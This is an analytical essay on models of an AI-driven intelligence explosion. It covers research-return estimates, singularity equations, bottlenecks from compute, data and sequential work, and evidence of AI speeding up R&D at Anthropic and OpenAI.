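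If AI systems do all the research, the number of AI researchers that can work at once is the available computing power, C, multiplied by software efficiency, A, so L = CA. Each doubling of A then doubles the number of researchers. This is more than steady growth requires if r is 1.4, so progress speeds up, and less than it requires if r is 0.8, so progress slows down. Growth is steady at r = 1, where λ equals β.

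In symbols, putting CA in place of L gives dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β). If computing power is fixed, δC^λ is just a constant, k, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = kA^p, with p = 1 + λ − β.

When the growth exponent p is 0, A grows linearly. When p is between 0 and 1, A grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. If p is 1/2, for example, A grows with the square of time. When p is 1, growth is exponential, and when p is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

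The letter r means different things in the original papers. Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β, while Ord uses it for the exponent p. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point, and they are equal whenever β is 1, so a reader can confuse them for a long time without noticing. In Forethought's example of the imaginary AI researcher, when successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, λ is 1 and β is about 0.58. λ/β is then about 1.7, but p is only about 1.4.

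The substitution L = CA holds almost by definition if A measures how efficiently an AI system runs. It is harder to justify if A measures how efficiently a laboratory can train a system of a given ability. Better training then produces more capable researchers rather than more of them, so Chan and colleagues have to assume that doubling training efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, which they call potentially questionable. If one brilliant researcher can do things that no number of mediocre ones could, the assumption understates the effect of better training.

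### Two loops that start at the same pace

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three subfields of AI research. They set the first doubling of A at 4.5 months, roughly the time better software has recently taken to double training efficiency. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. After between eight and nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

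Suppose instead that the first doubling also takes 4.5 months, but λ is 0.8 and β is 1.0. Each doubling then takes about 15% longer than the last, and nine doublings take about 75 months. I chose neither

 value from data, though an r of 0.8 lies inside the published range of uncertainty for two of the three subfields.

| Doubling of A | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01: months taken | Total so far | λ = 0.8, β = 1.0: months taken | Total so far |
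|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 5.9 | 15.6 |
| 6th | 1.2 | 15.2 | 9.0 | 39.3 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 13.6 | 75.1 |

After 17 months, software in the fast loop is about 500 times as efficient as at the start, and software in the slow loop is about ten times as efficient. Yet their second doublings differ by less than two months, so it is hard to tell early on which loop is running.

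The slow loop doesn't stop, either. In the model, A grows as the fifth power of time and improves 500-fold in a little over six years, which would still be a large gain. But by then its proportional growth rate is less than a third of what it was at the start.

A λ of 1.40 is strange. It means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, so that each of them achieves more in a crowd. One possible reason is that the estimates credit researchers with progress that really came from the growing supply of chips, a bias that Chan and colleagues think could inflate r. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99 and the loop would slow down very slightly with each doubling. (Fixing λ at 1 would probably change the estimate of β too, so this is only an illustration.)

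A λ above 1 may be less strange for machines. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, argued that human scientists can share only what they can put into words, while the parts of one large machine could share everything in full detail. He therefore expected a machine with n times the capacity to be much more than n times as productive. This is a reason to expect a high λ after automation, but the 1.40 comes from data on human researchers, to whom the argument does not apply.

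The example also starts at today's pace, as if the automated laboratory had no more research capacity than the human one, though Chan and colleagues themselves estimate that it would have far more. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and AI systems use about half a million on a research task lasting up to eight hours. If expert-level systems cost as much to run as today's systems, they could do the work of about twenty million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas the leading companies employ thousands.

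Taken literally, the equations imply that even a thousandfold increase in L would make progress 250 times as fast overnight if λ is 0.8. That figure is not credible, because economists have tested these equations only against growth of a few percent a year, and some problems have to be solved in sequence however many researchers there are. A more modest jump would shorten every doubling in the table by the same proportion, so the ratio between one doubling and the next would not change. A larger stock of chips would also leave that ratio unchanged, because C affects k but not p.

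*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model. It divides how much an improvement raises later research productivity by the rate at which further progress gets harder. This ratio works like the reproduction number of a disease. If it is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they die away. More money or more researchers speed up progress but do not by themselves move the ratio across this threshold.

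Burtsev simulates three organisations that each have a reproduction number below 1 but learn enough from one another to bring the network's number above 1. They take 2.8 years to get from his threshold for human-level AI to his threshold for superintelligence. Three laboratories that are more secretive take 6.1 years, despite having more research effort and shorter development cycles. The numbers are invented, but the simulation shows why it matters that the simpler equation treats all AI research as a single loop.

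### Growth that reaches infinity

In the fast loop, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months, at which point A becomes infinite. This is singular growth, which the equation dA/dt = kA^p produces whenever p is above 1.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec assumes that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add to knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the work instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, their speed becomes infinite in a finite time. This is the case p = 2, with λ = 1 and β = 0, so ideas never get harder to find.

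*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that a much smaller p still produces a singularity, only later, as long as p stays above 1. If A starts out growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year, it becomes infinite after one year when p is 2, ten years when p is 1.1, and a hundred years when p is 1.01. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) likewise finds that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

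The last of the three cases shows that the date of the singularity can be a poor guide to anything practical. After fifty years, halfway to the singularity, A has grown by a factor of about 10^30, while ordinary exponential growth from the same start would have multiplied it by about 5 × 10^21. Any real process would have reached some limit long before that difference mattered.

Almost everyone who works on these models expects the equation to fit for a while and then fail before A becomes infinite. According to Ord, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years, which again is p = 2. That pattern was a useful description for a very long time, but it broke down in the second half of the twentieth century, when the growth rate began to fall.

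An infinite value can also be harmless, depending on what A measures. Suppose A is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at some kind of task, A becomes infinite, but the system's success rate has only risen from about 99.99% to 100%.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Ord's simplest example is dA/dt = A log A, in which the percentage growth rate rises with the logarithm of A. If A starts at 10, it reaches about 500 after one unit of time, 24 million after two, and a number with 21 digits after three.

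The reason is that the time each doubling takes shrinks roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These fractions approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore can't fit into a finite period. They could if each took half as long as the one before, because 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 2.

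Something like A log A could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number grew, because they learned from each other's work. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist most associated with the singularity, preferred this equation to those with p above 1 because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

Ord concedes that the gap between exponential and singular growth is narrow here, and that growth could easily fall outside it if a little effort were duplicated or ideas were slightly harder to find. If research were a continuous process, the gap would be only of mathematical interest.

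### Rounds that take time

AI research advances in steps, however, because a system has to design, train and test a successor before the successor can contribute anything. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker from thirty metres away. The sound gets louder about every tenth of a second, the time it takes to travel that distance, and a smooth curve describes the growth well enough. In AI research the steps can last months or years, so a smooth curve can be misleading.

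If each round takes three months and squares the system's capability, growth is very fast, but only forty rounds happen in ten years. Each round turns one finite number into another, so capability is still finite after ten years, however large the gain per round. Singular growth requires infinitely many rounds before some date, so the time per round has to shrink towards zero.

The length of each round also has to shrink quickly enough for the total time to be finite, which is the same test as for the doublings. Rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on take infinitely long in total, while rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on take a finite time. If the total time is finite, even small gains can produce unlimited growth within it. Adding the same amount each round is enough, and so is adding 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, because that sum also grows without limit.

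Ord illustrates this with two loops. In one, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits. In the other, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second loop has a singularity. Ord concludes that the effect comes entirely from the generation time, which is mathematically correct. But after a million rounds, A has grown by only about 14 in the second loop, so we can infer very little about early growth from whether it is singular.

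The best-known model with a shrinking generation time goes back to Solomonoff. Ord's simplified version has the same loop as Yudkowsky's 1996 passage. AI researchers run on the chips they improve, so successive doublings of speed take two years, one year, six months and so on, and speed becomes infinite at the end of year four.

This version, like Moravec's, assumes that doublings never get harder. Relaxing that assumption has a modest effect. On Thorstad's figures for the chip industry, each doubling took roughly 15% more research effort than the last. If the same held here, each doubling would take about 57% as long as the one before instead of half as long, and the singularity would arrive after 4.7 years instead of four.

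Solomonoff himself modeled spending more carefully. He started from a time when computing costs halved every four years and AI systems together had the capacity of the whole computer science community. Spending adds to that capacity, which makes costs fall faster. If each year's spending were enough to buy the same capacity again at the initial price, capacity would become infinite after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it would take about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait for the singularity less than five times as long.

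He did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities of this kind in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down, and he thought the weak point was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. He still considered at least a hundredfold growth over the 11 years very likely.

The simple version gives a different result if no round can take less than three months, perhaps because somebody has to build the new machines. The first four doublings still finish after 24, 36, 42 and 45 months. The fifth would have taken six weeks but now takes three months, as does every later one. At the end of year four, when speed would have become infinite in the simple version, it is 32 times its starting value. It then grows sixteenfold every year.

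So the floor removes the singularity, but it leaves an acceleration that Chan and colleagues would probably call an intelligence explosion, since an advance that used to take two years now takes three months. A floor of one year would produce a much milder acceleration, with speed doubling every year instead of every two years.

Nobody knows how short a self-improvement loop can get for AI. The quickest loops, which change only the software around a model, can take seconds, but as Ord points out, they affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its own surrounding software might make some gains, but these would probably soon run out unless the model itself improved.

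In Burtsev's model, an improvement raises research productivity only after a delay, and extra effort can speed up the amplification only to a certain point. With a reproduction number of 2 and a delay of six months, the effect of an improvement can double no faster than every six months, however much a laboratory spends. Faster doubling requires stronger feedback or a shorter delay.

### How the growth ends

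Ord thinks it quite plausible that each round will improve AI by a roughly constant proportion while the rounds shorten to some minimum length. At first, people would do the research and A would grow exponentially at a human pace. As AI systems took over, the rounds would get shorter and the growth rate would climb. Once the rounds reached their minimum length, A would grow exponentially again, but at machine speed. Eventually the improvements would run out and A would level off.

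Only the second of these phases is faster than exponential. Someone who fitted a curve to that phase alone might predict a singularity, much as someone who saw only the first 45 months of Solomonoff's loop with a three-month floor would expect infinite speed by month 48.

The simplest equation for the levelling-off subtracts a term from exponential growth: dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. When A is 1% of K, the extra term reduces growth by 1%, too little to notice. When A is half of K, it reduces growth by half, and when A reaches K, growth stops.

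Many things could set K, and most would set it well below the level of the best possible mind. The best neural network might be far worse than some other kind of program on the same chips. The available training data might lack much of what a system would need to know. A loop might also stall because of a flaw in the system that started it. Ord warns against assuming that an explosion would end in something like omniscience, and because ceilings may differ, two explosions could end at different levels.

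Whether there is an explosion also depends on the ceiling. For progress to become ten times as fast in Chan and colleagues' example, A has to grow about 370-fold while r stays constant. If software could become only about thirty times as efficient on the same chips, it would reach the ceiling after five doublings and 14 months, when progress would be less than four times as fast as at the start.

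Estimates of how much room there is for improvement are close to guesswork. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) based its estimate on asking various people how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain, then having others review the answers. In the comments, one author accepted that the real uncertainty was far greater than the paper's range allowed for, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

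Burtsev builds the ceiling into his model by making progress harder as capability approaches a fixed frontier. Without any feedback from AI to research, his simulation takes 24 years to reach human-level AI and another 72 to reach superintelligence. Feedback too weak for gains ever to amplify themselves still shortens the step from human-level AI to superintelligence by about 19 years. With the strongest feedback he tries, that step takes less than six months, after which the frontier ends the acceleration. He chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, so these results are not forecasts, but they show that a self-limiting loop can still go from human-level AI to superintelligence very quickly.

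Progress also doesn't have to keep accelerating to be drastic. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring many of the dangers of an explosion. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months today, it would double about every two weeks with that speed-up. The nine doublings that take 17 months in Chan and colleagues' accelerating loop would take about four months.

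## Estimates of research returns and of the bottlenecks

No laboratory yet has AI systems doing all the research, so the published estimates of r come from human research. Most of them assume that researchers are the only scarce input. Even if r is above 1, a shortage of computing power or training data could hold the loop back, as could tasks that AI cannot do or work that simply takes time.

### Returns in chips and in AI software

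The figure Thorstad cites comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. The paper found that the number of researchers needed to double the density of transistors on a chip had risen eighteenfold since the early 1970s.

The same figures imply a high r, even though they sound like bad news for the hypothesis. Between 1971 and 2014, density doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only a little more than four times. Output therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of input, so r is about 5. This estimate doesn't carry over directly to AI, because Bloom and his colleagues measured effort by R&D spending, which pays for equipment as well as people, and r for people alone would be lower.

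Ho and Whitfill (2025) give the best-known estimates for AI in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They measured research input by counting papers on deep learning in each of three subfields. (Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of distinct authors.) They measured output using existing estimates of how quickly better software reduces the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance. If efficiency doubles every year, for example, and research input doubles every eighteen months, r is 1.5.

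The output estimates give only an average rate of improvement, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume that progress was steady from year to year. They used Bayesian inference, starting with deliberately vague assumptions about the exponents and narrowing them with the data. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

| Subfield | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.727–2.094 |
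| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 0.380–2.708 |
| Language models | 1.069–3.212 |

Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. The intervals are also calculated as if the model and the measurements were correct, so they don't include the uncertainty about whether paper counts are a good measure of research.

One known bias makes r look too high. Computing power grew quickly over the same years, and some of the progress credited to researchers depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that a team led by Hans Gundlach retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for an efficiency gain of about 6,900-fold between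 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale.

Other omissions make r look too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining (the initial training on a large body of data) and improvements in the tools around a model. They also count a better AI researcher as equal to some number of weaker ones, which may undervalue the better one.

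Counting papers to measure research effort could bias estimates of r in either direction. For example, language models use "residual connections", which draw heavily on work in computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the effort behind these models. The true r is higher than the estimate if the missing research grew more slowly than the counted research, and lower if it grew faster. It is also unclear how using the efficiency of training, rather than that of running a finished model, affects the estimates.

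Nobody can calculate the combined effect of these biases. The bias from growing computing power probably matters most for a software-driven explosion, because such an explosion would by definition have to happen without that growth.

Computer chess offers a partial check, because program ratings are a good record of output over time. In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated r for computer chess at 0.83, with a range of roughly 0.53 to 1.12. Chess programming is a small field and may be a poor guide to AI research, but this lower estimate is a concern because it is based on better output data.

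Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate from OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing power about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency across the field improved about threefold. They guess that two-thirds of research spending goes on computing power and weight the inputs accordingly. This gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold, whereas the estimate based on counting papers is above it.

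The companies could reduce some of this uncertainty without any experiment by publishing figures that only they have. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask for data on how fast software efficiency is growing inside the laboratories and how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and AI labour.

### Computing power for experiments

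AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the researchers multiply while the stock of chips stays the same, each has fewer chips for experiments. How much this slows them down depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, more thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments, perhaps because researchers choose and design their experiments better. If it is 0, more of one is useless without more of the other.

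Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the usual test, whether r is above 1, is correct only if the elasticity is also above 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles research effort, so r must be high enough to make up the difference. If the elasticity is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping. Growth could then keep accelerating only if a fixed human staff could have made it accelerate anyway, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

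Even in the middle case, where computing power has two-thirds of the weight in research, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only about 26%. Ho and Whitfill conclude that one should then divide their estimates of r by three. The central estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and even the top of its interval falls to about 1.07.

An elasticity below 1 still allows a burst of progress, which could be large, before the ceiling. Tom Davidson calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that with an elasticity of about 0.83, unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress about thirtyfold. That would be an intelligence explosion in the sense used by Chan and colleagues, though progress could not keep accelerating forever.

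The maximum speed-up is very sensitive to the elasticity. If labour and computing power start with equal weight, the same formula gives a maximum of about 500-fold for an elasticity of 0.9, threefold for 0.61 and twofold for 0.5. A small error in the elasticity can therefore change whether the predicted speed-up is large enough to count as an explosion.

Very low elasticities of substitution between computing power and researchers look implausible if the scarce input is computing power as such. Computing power per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude over the history of AI, and a shortage of either input has not halted progress. But this is much weaker evidence if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, because those experiments have become enormously more expensive.

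Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity under both assumptions. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the companies' mix of computing power and staff changed as relative prices changed. One version of the estimate uses labour and computing power as the inputs. The other replaces computing power with the number of "frontier experiments", defined as a company's research computing power divided by the computing power used to train its models that year.

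| Data | Elasticity with computing power | Elasticity with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

In the main result, labour replaces computing power easily and does not replace frontier experiments at all. (A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

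The two versions give different results because the first uses the price of computing and the second uses the price of an experiment on the scale of the largest training run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages while the largest training run grows a thousandfold. An experiment on that scale is now a hundred times more expensive relative to wages. If a company spends a growing share of its budget on computing over this period, it appears in the first version to be switching to something that has become cheaper, which suggests that computing can replace people. In the second version, the company is spending more on something that has become more expensive, which suggests that the company cannot do without it.

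Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the answer, but it changes the answer completely. This would be good evidence for the second version if they had separate data on research computing power. They did not, so they assumed it was one-third of training computing power for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant and puts the size of training runs on both sides of the equation, which may cause some of the change in the answer. They also warn that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong.

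The results in the other column are also less certain than they look. Whitfill and Wu say their checks give qualitatively similar results, but one check gives 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold of 1. The margin of error for that figure includes 1. The data are much too limited to show which case the laboratories are in.

Better software may not remove the limit that computing power places on experiments. Forethought argues that it reduces the computing power an experiment needs, which is true if the experiment stays the same. But better software also makes the next frontier model better for the same computing power. If researchers need to test their ideas on models comparable to that one, they can run only as many tests as before.

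It would help if small experiments became steadily better at predicting the results of large ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs. But Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that matter most at large scale tend to take the most computing power to find and validate.

Experiments could separate these possibilities much better than old company accounts can. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. If those with a tenth of the budget found nearly as many useful improvements, the bottleneck would look weak. They also suggest checking how many methods that work in small training runs still work in larger ones. The last step of that test needs a frontier-sized run, so only a few companies could complete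 it.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

The equation for r assumes that AI systems do all of the research. If people still have to do part of it, they may become the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks would constrain progress, so the evidence on this bottleneck comes mostly from models.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research whose advances help one another, in an economy where higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. In the model, tasks that are hard to automate do not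 prevent this as long as automation advances fast enough. However, the result covers hardware and the wider economy as well as software, and whether automation is advancing fast enough would have to be measured.

Tadepalli tries to measure it for software alone. He separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) from efficiency (the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power). An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the people doing the remaining tasks limit the pace of research. Improving capability alone spreads a fixed number of chips over more and more tasks, without increasing the AI workforce.

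Human researchers can slow progress less than expected, because they can all move to the tasks that AI cannot do. If AI does nine-tenths of the work at no cost, and no task can substitute for another, research becomes at most ten times as fast, which is Thorstad's figure. Tadepalli assumes that tasks can partly substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. The limit is then about 370 times the output of the human staff alone.

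Tadepalli estimates how fast capability grows using the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is how long a task takes a human when an AI system can complete it at a given success rate, here 50%. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. He calculates from the lengths of the 96 tasks in METR's collection that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work it could not do before. An AI system that could do 90% of research could therefore do 96% after one more doubling.

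This gives returns of 3.45 for capability, where anything above 1 is enough. Returns for efficiency are only 1.07, because efficiency has grown at a continuous rate of 92% a year and research staff at 86%. If they were about 6% lower, they would be 1.

Tadepalli then recalculated the result 200,000 times, drawing each input at random from its plausible range. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. In 49% of the draws, both were above 1, though he warns against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion.

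The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle depends on METR's tasks resembling AI research. If the work that AI cannot yet do contains more very long projects than METR's collection suggests, AI takes over less of it with each doubling of the time horizon. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling lets AI do about 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%. He also assumes that the length of a task determines whether AI can do it, but choosing a research direction might take a person an afternoon and still be harder for AI than a month of programming.

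The estimate of 1.07 for efficiency returns is fragile for other reasons. Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency growth, which range from 9% to 117% a year. Using only the lowest would put the returns at about 0.1, and using only the highest would put them at about 1.4. His model also leaves out computing power for experiments. Counting it as a research input, with the weights Ho and Whitfill use for OpenAI, lowers the returns to about 0.8.

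Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish this rate, among other figures. Capability would be easier to estimate from a real list of research tasks. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has taken over each, but it has published only the totals.

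### Training data

AI systems have learned largely from internet text and human demonstrations. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, according to a projection that Chan and colleagues cite. People may also find it hard to demonstrate anything useful to a system better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, developers have found a way around the shortage of data: a model makes many attempts at a problem, a computer checks them, and the model learns from those that succeed. This method should work fairly well for AI research, because an AI system can change a training program and see whether it runs faster. It is harder to use in biology, where checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment. A shortage of data might therefore limit progress in other fields while AI systems rapidly become better at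 improving AI, which is why Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities.

It is unclear how much past software progress came from better data. Ho and Whitfill say that if most of it did, they might think a software-driven explosion less likely. But AI systems can also filter data, check it and write new problems, so they might improve their own training data. Researchers cannot separate the effects of data and algorithms using historical papers, because the two changed together. They could instead train old and new algorithms on both old and new data and compare the results.

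### Work that has to happen in sequence

Long training runs are the most obvious delay that extra researchers cannot remove. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow progress. Better software can shorten a three-month run that aims at a fixed level of ability, but a laboratory that wants the best possible model may still train for three months to get a better one.

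Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, generalizes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Trammell objects to the overnight leaps that the usual equation allows, because no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. A good simulator would let them test many changes at once, but somebody would have to develop it first.

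He therefore adds to the model the technology for dividing up research and combining the results. If this technology improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual test for an explosion still holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology being researched, an explosion still happens, but it is slower. If it can only sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

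In Trammell's model, an r above 1 is no longer enough to establish an explosion on fixed inputs, though an r below 1 still rules one out. He thinks automating R&D will probably produce a technological explosion anyway, but he considers the usual evidence for it incomplete, especially the evidence about when it would happen.

Like Solomonoff, Trammell expects AI researchers to share knowledge more easily than people do, but he treats this as a large one-time gain. Copies also tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did.

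Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. The results would show how many agents can work on a problem before they begin to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. Holding the period fixed helps to separate the effect of crowding from the increasing difficulty of finding improvements as work goes on, which is hard to do when estimating r from historical data.

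*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more pessimistic about experiments of this kind. It argues that agents that cannot yet do all of AI research will run into diminishing returns because of the parts they cannot do, even if later systems that can do everything would not. This is a good objection to Trammell's test, where a disappointing result could reflect the weakness of today's agents. It is a much weaker objection to the proposal to check whether methods from small training runs still work in large ones, because that depends on how neural networks behave, not on who does the research.

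## What can be observed of AI speeding up its own development

Most of the estimates so far are based on research done by people. By 2026, AI systems were doing enough of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI that it became possible to look for the feedback loop directly. The two companies measure how much of the work AI does, and METR has begun to check whether the companies' models are improving faster than before.

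### METR at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training runs, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

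The public part of the case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval assumes one way of analysing the data, and others give estimates from 1.1, a barely noticeable change, to 2.9. METR gets only 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

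The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and otherwise kept the same pace. That is hard to argue when the unreleased models are included, but a jump could still account for part of the acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong user redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. Anthropic attributed the gains in the first Mythos model to human research, so under this fit AI would account for less of the acceleration.

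METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would, without AI's help, now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

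One such factor, reinforcement learning, could explain much of the speed-up. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited that change to AI assistance, because coding agents were not good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

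I

 think this is the best of the rival explanations, and it would predict no further acceleration until somebody finds another new method of training. METR saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and may have had good reasons to reject it. If so, those reasons are not in the part that outsiders can read.

### How much of the work AI does

Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's own figures for how much of its R&D work AI did autonomously, with people supervising only in broad terms. In March 2026 the share was 1%, and by August it had reached 26%.

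This is a very fast rise, but on its own it is little evidence of how much faster research has become. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because people also use AI for the other 74%, or smaller, if the work that AI took over never limited the pace of research.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. This growth is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers find the models useful. But the share measures only how much compute goes into AI labour, and the feedback loop depends on how much research progress that labour produces.

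The amount of code is closer to an output. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has explained why research need not be going anything like eight times as fast. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time, and every line still needed the usual planning and checking, even instant code could only double the number of lines merged. If that number has risen eightfold, engineers must be putting much less other work into each line. For example, they may be trying out many more ideas and finding good ones about as rarely as before.

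In surveys, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, while technical workers questioned by METR put the figure between 1.4 and 2. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing, and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers. A controlled trial in early 2025 found that AI made engineers less productive. Newer trials are harder to run because many programmers now refuse to work without AI.

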